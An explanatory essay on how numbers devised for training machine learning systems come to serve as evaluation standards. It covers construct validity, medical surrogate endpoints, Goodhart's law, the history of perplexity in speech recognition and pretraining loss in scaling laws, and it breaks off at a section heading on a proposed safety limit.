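# How quantities used to train machine learning systems become standards for evaluating them

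## The roles a number can play and what it takes to validate one

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Fitting requires a number that measures how wrong the program currently is, which a computer can then reduce. Judging the finished program also requires a number, since researchers want to know whether this year's system beats last year's, and companies and regulators want to know whether it is good or safe enough to use. These are separate jobs in principle, but numbers devised for one end up being used for the other. A quantity that engineers devised to guide training appears some years later in papers' results tables, or a score meant for comparing finished systems becomes a training target for new ones. This can be harmless, and is sometimes an improvement, but evidence that a number is trustworthy for one job doesn't automatically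 apply to the other.

### Training and testing a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, contains a very large set of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the model reads huge amounts of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position. A formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number, which here is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a mechanical check, such as whether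 code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second model that developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

A low loss on the training text shows little by itself, because a model can memorise it. Developers therefore measure performance on a held-out test set. A benchmark is a public version of this arrangement. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) break a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a fixed split of the data into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard. They trace the practice to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted a way to tell whether the artificial intelligence researchers it funded were making progress.

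The average error on a held-out test set is a good estimate of the average error on new data from the same source, provided that the test data played no part in building the model, is a random sample from a stable source, and is large enough. This guarantee covers only that problem and the metric used to score it. Someone has to choose the metric, and as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, it need not be the loss used to train the model.

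### Four roles

A number is a training objective when the training procedure adjusts a model's weights to raise or lower it. Pretraining loss and reward are examples. "Training signal" is a slightly broader term that also covers numbers developers use to select training data or choose among candidate outputs.

A development check is a quick measurement that engineers take, perhaps many times a day, to see whether their last change helped. It has to use few resources, but it doesn't have to be very accurate, because a wrong reading wastes one experiment and better evidence usually comes later. People outside the team don't need to accept it.

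A published standard is a number that a community agrees to accept as grounds for saying that one system is better or safer than another. It appears in papers and on leaderboards, and its errors do more harm because they influence what a whole field works on. Finally, a gate is a number on which a decision depends, such as whether to release a model.

The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. A development check that a team consults a thousand times is already a weak training signal, because the team keeps the changes that raise the number and drops the rest. This selects for a higher number even though no procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise it.

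Gates are particularly hard to validate because several inferences separate the measurement from the decision. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a typical sequence: a model scores well on a set of tests, people read the score as general reasoning ability, they expect a product built on the model to do professional work, they expect human reviewers to catch its errors, and on that basis someone authorises its use. The conclusion could lack support even if a sound study backed each step, because what one study measures isn't what the next one starts from. In Reynolds's example from legal research, vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

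### Proxies, targets and constructs

No instrument measures translation quality or harmlessness directly, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real target. Validating a proxy means collecting evidence that it varies with the target. For a translation metric, this usually involves comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations, a practice called meta-evaluation.

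Psychologists worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) begin with the easy case, where the tester has an independent criterion. A test of manipulating blocks is useful to an employer if its scores correlate with how well people later do the job, even if the employer doesn't care about the skill itself. For a trait like anxiety, no criterion is good enough, because even a psychiatrist's rating is a fallible measure. Cronbach and Meehl call such a trait a construct, meaning a postulated attribute that no single measurement defines. Evidence that a test measures a construct has to come from a pattern of results.

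Their example is a hypothetical test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure is enough to show how well X predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So they add more findings. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they rule out ambition.

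Machine learning has borrowed this with little change. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish them from benchmarks that measure something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the psychologists' terms for these two requirements, convergent and discriminant validity.

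Many benchmark builders don't check construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and that count was generous because it included articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of harmlessness.

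But Cronbach and Meehl also argue that a proxy can legitimately overtake the criterion that first validated it. People accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and nobody now would correct a thermometer by touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because its scores tended to match schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if a pupil scored high but three teachers were unimpressed, a psychologist would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement. So it isn't in itself a mistake to trust a number over human judgement. But there were strong reasons to trust the thermometer. Different observers got the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury rose.

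### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers require stricter validation, for reasons that apply to any number people intend to change. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour response, that a clinical trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Surrogates are common because the real outcome may take years to observe. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition.

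Validating a surrogate requires showing both that patients with a better marker have better outcomes (individual-level association) and that treatments that improve the marker more also improve outcomes more (trial-level association). The first doesn't imply the second because, as *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains, a treatment may act on the marker without changing the outcome. Health agencies rank the evidence accordingly. The scheme in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* puts biological plausibility at the bottom, association among patients in the middle, and association among treatment effects at the top.

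The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when the top level is missing. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. The trial took patients in whom a drug had already done so and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%) over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial because more than twice as many patients had died on the drugs as on placebo, even though the drugs had improved the marker.

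Blood pressure is a well-validated surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which the reduction in strokes, heart failure and deaths was proportional to the fall in pressure. They note that the benefit differed between classes of drug, and that evidence from drugs doesn't settle whether the same fall in pressure brings as much benefit when it comes from renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys. Surrogates in cancer have a poorer record. In one systematic review, about half had only a low trial-level correlation with survival (0.7 or less), and 23% reached 0.85.

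In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed one of the oldest criteria for a surrogate, which is that the marker should have the same relation to the outcome in treated and untreated patients. In machine learning, this would mean that a score of 80 indicates the same quality whether or not the system was trained on the score. Correlating a metric with human ratings across existing systems provides individual-level evidence. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to optimise systems against the metric and then have people judge the results.

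### Whole systems and single outputs

Agreement between a metric and human judges also depends on whether researchers compare them on whole systems or on single outputs. For a system-level correlation, researchers average the metric's scores and the human ratings over each system's outputs, then correlate the two averages across systems. A segment-level correlation uses the scores and ratings of single outputs, such as the translation of one sentence.

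*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds across earlier studies that metrics tend to do better on whole systems than on single sentences. Averaging explains much of this. Suppose a metric's random error on one sentence is ten times as large as the typical difference between two systems. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, the error shrinks by a factor of about 32, to roughly a third of that difference. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that favours the same system on every sentence.

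Most of the data comes from machine translation, where the annual WMT conference runs a contest for metrics alongside the one for translation systems. On the contest's 2024 English–German data, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a segment-level correlation of 0.42 for the best metric and 0.20 for BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. (These figures average the correlation within each sentence; other ways of grouping the scores give somewhat different figures.) The best metric for ranking systems may not be the best for scoring single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models were ahead at ranking systems in the 2025 contest, while simpler metrics that compare each output with a human reference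 translation came top on single segments. The organisers found this surprising and did not fully explain it.

The distinction between system-level and segment-level agreement matters when a metric changes role. A published standard is used to compare systems, so it should be validated by system-level agreement. A reward is applied to one output at a time. If developers train on a metric with excellent system-level agreement but poor segment-level agreement, its random errors will mostly average out over many updates, but training will amplify any systematic bias.

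Even when a metric is used only to compare systems, relying on it alone can produce precise but wrong estimates. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, repeatedly sampled WMT data and built 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a metric in which a language model grades translations. The intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. To fix this, they use the metric to score a large sample and correct its bias with human ratings of a much smaller one. A bad metric then saves little human work but does no other harm. When metric-scored outputs are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%.

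### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in statistics is apt to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version includes a mechanism for the breakdown. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

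Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy also selects for noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the top scorers rank highly partly because their errors happened to raise their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is fairly mild. Higher scores still go with more of the goal, though less than the scores suggest, and anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

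In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between readings and damage worked out in ordinary weather fails in a storm. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary weather contain no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

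Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Researchers competing for a place on a leaderboard can be in much the same position as the breeders.

The harm from optimizing a metric depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest model, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the highest scores. This can happen even when the correlation is good over the ordinary range of scores.

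### The same metric on different systems

A validated metric can stop working even though its formula stays the same. Suppose score = quality + flaw, where "flaw" is anything other than quality that raises the score, such as padding, and the two vary independently across systems. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the correlation between score and quality is the standard deviation of quality divided by the square root of the sum of the variances of quality and flaw.

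At the time of the validation study, quality has a spread of 3 and flaw a spread of 1. The metric's correlation with quality is 3/√10, or 0.95, and most people would accept the metric on that evidence. Developers then optimise their systems against the metric. Good ideas circulate, so the systems end up close together in quality, with a spread of 0.5. Developers have meanwhile raised the flaw by very different amounts, and its spread is now 3. Because the systems have changed, the correlation falls to 0.5/√9.25, or 0.16, even though the metric is the same.

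| Systems | Spread of quality | Spread of flaw | Correlation of score with quality | Average extra quality per extra point of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At validation | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Quality narrows only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Flaw widens only | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| After optimisation | 0.5 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.16 shows that the score is no longer useful for ranking the systems. It doesn't show that optimisation did harm, since the systems' average quality may have risen throughout.

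A metric's correlation with human ratings can fall sharply when the systems being compared are closer in quality, even if no one has gamed the metric. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked at 22 English–German systems from the 2019 WMT contest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 when two outliers were removed. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Mathur and colleagues also warn that correlations over a handful of similar systems are unstable and may be mostly chance. A drop could therefore mean that the metric's flaw has grown, or only that the systems have become hard to tell apart. Only fresh human judgements of the new systems can distinguish between these explanations.

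There are four things to find out about any number that has moved from one role to another: what its makers built it for, who gave it the new role, what anyone checked at that time and on which systems, and what happened to the real target once people began to optimise the number.

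## Perplexity in speech recognition: from the difficulty of a task to the quality of a model

In the 1970s, researchers often tested speech recognition programs on artificial languages, in which a small grammar determined the permitted sentences. An error rate of 5% meant little without some idea of how hard the language was to recognize. At a 1977 meeting of the Acoustical Society of America, Frederick Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker of IBM proposed a measure of that difficulty called perplexity.

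Until then researchers had measured a task's difficulty by vocabulary size or by the branching factor, the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point. Both can mislead. Suppose a grammar allows only two-word sentences, in which the first word is always "show" and the second is any of 999 ship names. Its branching factor is (1 + 999)/2, or 500, which suggests a language of 500 × 500 = 250,000 sentences, but the grammar allows only 999. Its perplexity is 31.6, and a grammar with about 32 choices at each position would allow roughly 999 sentences. The 1977 abstract lists three real tasks on which the measures disagree in the same way.

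| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

Carnegie Mellon's task, CMU-AIX05, had four times the vocabulary of IBM's Raleigh task and almost five times the branching factor, but a lower perplexity. IBM had a stake in this result, since ARPA (now DARPA) was funding speech research at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that his IBM group adopted perplexity because ARPA's researchers had introduced the "false measure" of branching factor. He also noted that such measures are only approximate, because they ignore which words sound alike.

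### Average log probability as a number of choices

To compute perplexity on a text, take the probability that a language model gave to each word that actually came next, given the words before it. Take the logarithm of each probability to base 2, change its sign, and average over the text. This is the average log loss, L, in bits per word:

L = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(w₁) + log₂ p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log₂ p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

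Perplexity is 2 raised to the power L. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, this equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the words. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/k, the perplexity is exactly k. People therefore read perplexity as an effective number of choices. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if 100 words had been equally likely.

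Suppose a model gave the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 2.25 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 2.25, or about 4.8.

Now suppose these are the model's fixed probabilities for the four words of a tiny language, whose speakers use all four equally often and at random. Over a long text the model's perplexity is still 4.8, because each loss occurs a quarter of the time. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the number of words to choose from, and no model could do better in the long run. So the 4 is a property of the language, and the other 0.8 comes from the model's errors.

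### How a property of tasks became a score for models

IBM's researchers knew the true probability of every sentence in their artificial grammars, so they could calculate the perplexity of the task itself. Around 1978 they moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. An acoustic model gave the probability of the sound given the words, and a language model gave the probability of the words themselves. The recogniser searched for the word sequence with the highest product of the two. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so the group estimated them from counts of three-word sequences, called trigrams. The perplexity they computed therefore depended on both how predictable the language was and how good their estimates were.

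The group taught its methods in courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. Meanwhile, DARPA had begun testing its contractors' recognisers on a shared task called Resource Management, which consisted of naval queries with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues at the company BBN report in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (1989) that BBN documented three standard grammars for these tests and labelled them by perplexity: 1,000 (any word could follow any other), 60 and 10. BBN also wrote a technical note on exactly how to measure perplexity on a set of test sentences. Perplexity still described the task, and all the laboratories used the same grammars so that a difference in error rate would reflect the recogniser.

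Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, reversed this arrangement by fixing the text and inviting people to vary the model. The five IBM researchers trained a trigram model on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of varied prose published in 1961. The average log loss, also called cross-entropy, was 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.43 for the standard Unix compression program. They called their paper "a gauntlet thrown down" to computational linguists and hoped that others would beat the figure. Competitors needed no recogniser and only a modest research budget. They wrote that models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance" in speech recognition, translation and spelling correction, but they offered no measurements to support this.

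Other researchers were already treating lower perplexity as progress. In the same year, *Improvements in Stochastic Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld and Huang, 1992) presented a correction to a standard model as an improvement because it reduced perplexity by up to 6%. Twenty-five years later, a results table for a billion-word benchmark in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) consisted of model names, sizes and perplexities: 67.6 for the best model based on five-word sequences, 51.3 for a recurrent neural network and 41.0 for a combination.

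Perplexity was easy to adopt as a score partly because developers were already optimising it during training. They usually fit a statistical language model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Perplexity is that product raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of words, so maximising the text's probability minimises its perplexity. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* explains that the entropy of the text is fixed, so training can only reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model's errors.

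Training and evaluation therefore used the same formula on different texts, and the results could differ greatly. One of BBN's statistical grammars had a perplexity of about 20 on its training data and about 60 on independent test data. Pure maximum likelihood also gives zero probability to any three-word sequence missing from the training text, and one such sequence in a test text makes the perplexity infinite. IBM's researchers avoided this by mixing the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words, with weights chosen to fit a held-out portion of the data.

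Perplexity began as a measure of a task's difficulty, not as a training signal, and later became a standard for evaluating models. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, it had always been equivalent to the training objective.

### How well perplexity predicts recognition errors

Users of a recogniser care about its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in a correct transcript. When researchers use the same test speech and change only the recogniser's language model, perplexity usually predicts the error rate well. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* gives results from 1988 on the Resource Management task. The error rate was 29.4% without a language model, 6.3% with a list of permitted word pairs (perplexity about 60) and 4.2% with probabilities for word pairs (perplexity about 20). Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition,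 automatic and otherwise* (2013) describes a similar experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The error rate was 5.1% at a perplexity of 58, 7.4% at 110, 32.8% at 742 and 69.2% at 4,987.

Perplexity does much worse as a measure of how hard different tasks are, which was its original purpose. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists typical results for several American test sets. An air-travel task with a perplexity of 12 and Resource Management with 60 both had error rates of 4%. Conversational speech had a lower perplexity than broadcast news (100–150 compared with 200–250) but a higher error rate (30% compared with 20%). According to ISIP, performance usually depends most on whether likely, interchangeable words sound alike. The same page quotes a May 2000 formula from William Fisher of the US standards institute NIST, which estimates the error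 rate as −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity). The formula gives about 26% for Resource Management, so it can't be a general law.

Even on a single task, two models with the same perplexity can produce quite different error rates. Two BBN grammars each had a perplexity of about 60, but their error rates on independent test data were 10% and 22%. The worse one was a list of permitted word pairs, and it did badly partly because the test sentences contained pairs not on the list.

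Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, deliberately matched two language models on perplexity and found that their error rates differed. They knew that mixture models, which combine several smaller models specialised by topic or style, often had lower perplexity than a plain trigram model without making fewer errors. So they reduced the mixture's training data to 42% of the original, which gave both models a perplexity of 134.4. The trigram model's error rate was 37.9% and the mixture's was 39.3%. The two models' probabilities for the words in the test text had almost the same distribution, so Clarkson and Robinson concluded that the difference had to come from the probabilities given to other words. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct word, but a recogniser has to choose between that word and alternatives, so it also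 matters whether the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of words or concentrated on a few rivals.

Clarkson and Robinson then built 50 language models and calculated how closely several measures correlated with word error rate. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.955. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, had a correlation of 0.80 on its own. Counting the words to which the model gave a very low probability, as IBM researchers had done, gave 0.83. The best measure combined the log probability of the correct word with a little of the entropy and reached 0.971. They call this considerably better than perplexity, but much of the gain comes from the logarithm, since the average log probability alone had a correlation of 0.966.

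A measure with a correlation above 0.95 across 50 very different models can still misjudge any two similar ones, as Mathur and colleagues found for translation metrics. Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Roni Rosenfeld reported in 1998 that perplexity predicted error rates very well among n-gram models (models, such as trigram models, that use counts of short word sequences) trained on text of the same kind as the speech. It did less well when the comparison included other types of model. The researchers tried measures that used more of the model's probabilities. They also tried simulating a recogniser's list of competing word sequences. These substitutes did better than perplexity on the more varied models, but the researchers judged none accurate enough to replace a real recognition test.

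Clarkson and Robinson also optimised systems against a measure and checked the outcome, which the first section described as the equivalent of a drug trial. Developers normally chose the weights of a mixture model to minimise perplexity. In earlier work, this had not reduced errors even when the weights were fitted to the correct transcript of the test speech, so poor generalisation is unlikely to explain the result. When Clarkson and Robinson chose the weights with the combined measure instead, error rates fell in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The overall difference was statistically significant but small, so optimising perplexity did little damage here, though it mostly wasted effort.

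Later researchers described the relationship as a power law, in which multiplying perplexity by some factor multiplies the error rate by that factor raised to a fixed exponent. Klakow and Peters studied this systematically in 2002 and found that it held approximately. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on modern neural recognisers, which have already learned something about likely word sequences from transcribed speech. For English audiobooks, the exponent was about 0.27 at perplexities below 50 and 0.09 above, so halving perplexity would reduce errors by about 17% in the lower range and 6% in the higher. For spontaneous Spanish speech, the exponents were 0.046 and 0.014, so halving perplexity would reduce errors by 3% at most. In Lee and Chen's older recogniser, lowering perplexity from 110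 to 58 removed nearly a third of the errors.

The effect was weaker in Spanish, probably in part because the language model added less new information. The English model's training text was about 80 times as long as the recogniser's transcripts, while the Spanish model's was only about 6 times as long. The effect also depends on how well the recogniser itself models language. In one type of English recogniser, external language models with a perplexity above roughly 100 all gave about the same error rate. That recogniser's internal language model had an estimated perplexity of 110, so external models with a higher perplexity added little.

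Zeineldeen and colleagues varied the temperature of one language model, a setting that makes all its predictions more or less confident without changing the order of the candidate words. On one test set, perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, while the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. At each temperature they had readjusted how heavily the recogniser weighted the language model, which cancelled most of the effect. A fourfold difference in perplexity between separately trained models would normally mean a very large gap in quality, but here it reflected only miscalibrated confidence, which the recogniser could correct.

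### Conditions for a fair comparison

Perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text, divided into the same units. The 1.75 bits per character that Brown and colleagues reported equals a perplexity of 3.4 per character. The Brown Corpus has nearly six characters for each word or punctuation mark, so the same model on the same text has a perplexity of roughly 1,200 per word. Brown and colleagues chose characters as the unit so that competitors wouldn't have to agree on a vocabulary.

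Perplexity also depends on how a model handles unknown words. Many language models have a fixed vocabulary and replace every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. Because that symbol is much easier to predict than the word it replaces, a smaller vocabulary lowers perplexity. A model with no vocabulary would predict "unknown" every time and achieve a perfect perplexity of 1. Leaving unknown words out of the calculation also lowers perplexity, since rare words are usually hard to predict. Brown and colleagues avoided this by making their model spell out each unknown word, using about 6.6 bits per character, as if all 95 printable characters were equally likely. Their vocabulary of 293,181 entries covered 99% of the corpus, so the spelling added only 0.08 bits to the total.

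Small conventions can have large effects on perplexity. Zeineldeen and colleagues measured Qwen2, a general-purpose language model, on their English test speech. When they marked the end of a sentence with a line break instead of the model's usual end symbol, the smaller version's perplexity fell from 355.5 to 167.4, while its word error rate stayed at 4.42%.

Perplexity's scale can also exaggerate progress. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman combined several techniques and reduced perplexity by 38% to 50%, depending on the amount of training data. A 50% reduction in perplexity lowers log loss by one bit per word, which is a 12.5% reduction for a model that started at 8 bits per word.

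### Models that give no probabilities

Perplexity also restricts which models can be compared. A model has a perplexity only if it gives every possible next word a probability and these probabilities add up to one. A program that only ranks the candidates, or classifies sentences as acceptable or not, has no perplexity, even if it might help a recogniser. Researchers who build such a program can't show progress on the field's standard measure, so they have a reason to work on something else. A standard can therefore narrow the range of methods researchers try, even if it ranks the eligible models correctly.

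It is odd to insist on true probabilities in speech recognition, because recognisers distort them anyway. In a comment on the Language Log post, the speech researcher Vincent Vanhoucke notes that recognisers raise the language model's probability to a power, typically 12 to 16, before combining it with the acoustic model's. One alternative that Clarkson and Robinson tested, the average log rank, uses only the position of the correct word in the model's ordered list of candidates, so any program that can rank words could be scored on it. Its correlation with word error rate was 0.967, at least as good as perplexity's.

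Still, there were good reasons to keep perplexity. It is easy to compute and requires no human ratings or labels, only text that the model hasn't seen. Average rank has these advantages too, but it doesn't reward accurate probabilities. A model that lists the words in the right order gets the best possible rank score even if its probabilities are badly wrong, whereas expected log loss is lowest when the model gives each word its true probability. In the four-word language, the model that gave a probability of 1/2 to a word that speakers used a quarter of the time had the higher loss. A recogniser can correct overconfidence by adjusting one weight, as the temperature experiment showed, but when a model is used to compress text, misjudged probabilities make the compressed text longer.

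Perplexity is also hard to game. The model is tested on text that other people have already written and produces none of its own for a judge to overrate, so padding or a pleasing style can't help. The main way to cheat is to use the test text when building the model. Brown and colleagues warned that a model could then give that text a probability of one and every other text of the same length zero, and that even knowing which words appear in it would improve the score. Because perplexity is hard to game, its logarithm, known as pretraining loss, later became attractive for scaling laws and for OpenAI's 2026 proposal of a safety limit.

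## Pretraining loss as a measure of capability and a proposed safety limit

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that test loss falls as a power law when developers add weights, training text or computation, as long as the other two are not in short supply. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so using ten times as much multiplied the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89. A company could therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before training it.

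Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the loss L uses natural logarithms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so developers with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more text. The DeepMind team concluded that earlier developers had made their models too large. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used similar computation but had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's predicted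 loss was only 0.05 lower, but it scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%.

OpenAI was already making such forecasts in 2023. Its GPT-4 technical report describes a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. A write-up hosted by the software company Weights & Biases describes the same practice for GPT-4.5. OpenAI preferred loss on this code to public benchmarks because benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data drawn from much of the internet. OpenAI therefore used the loss formula as a training objective, a planning tool and an internal measure before anyone there proposed it as a shared standard.

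### Loss and performance on tasks

Predicting a model's loss is different from predicting what it will be able to do. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues studied the connection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same data and testing them at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On MMLU and school maths problems, scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This would explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, since loss falls smoothly but scores start to rise only after it passes a threshold.

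*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different developers on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between a model's average score and the number of bits it needed to encode each character of text. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Samir Gadre and colleagues, 2024) used small models to predict the average error of larger ones over a set of tasks, with a twentieth of the computation. Such averages are easier to predict than performance on single tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier results and found that task performance followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases.

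Two models can also have the same loss and different abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Hong Liu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with artificial languages simple enough for models to reach the lowest possible loss. When the researchers kept training after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm, the loss stayed the same but performance after fine-tuning differed. Models did better when small changes to their weights raised the loss only slightly, which suggests that training had found a more robust solution. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, haven't reached the lowest possible loss on real text, so the experiment doesn't show how often models with the same loss differ in ability in practice.

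In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned both to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although the extra pretraining had improved the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

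All these studies tested loss as a measure of progress, for which a strong average relationship between loss and capability is enough. None examined whether a particular loss value marks a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's proposal

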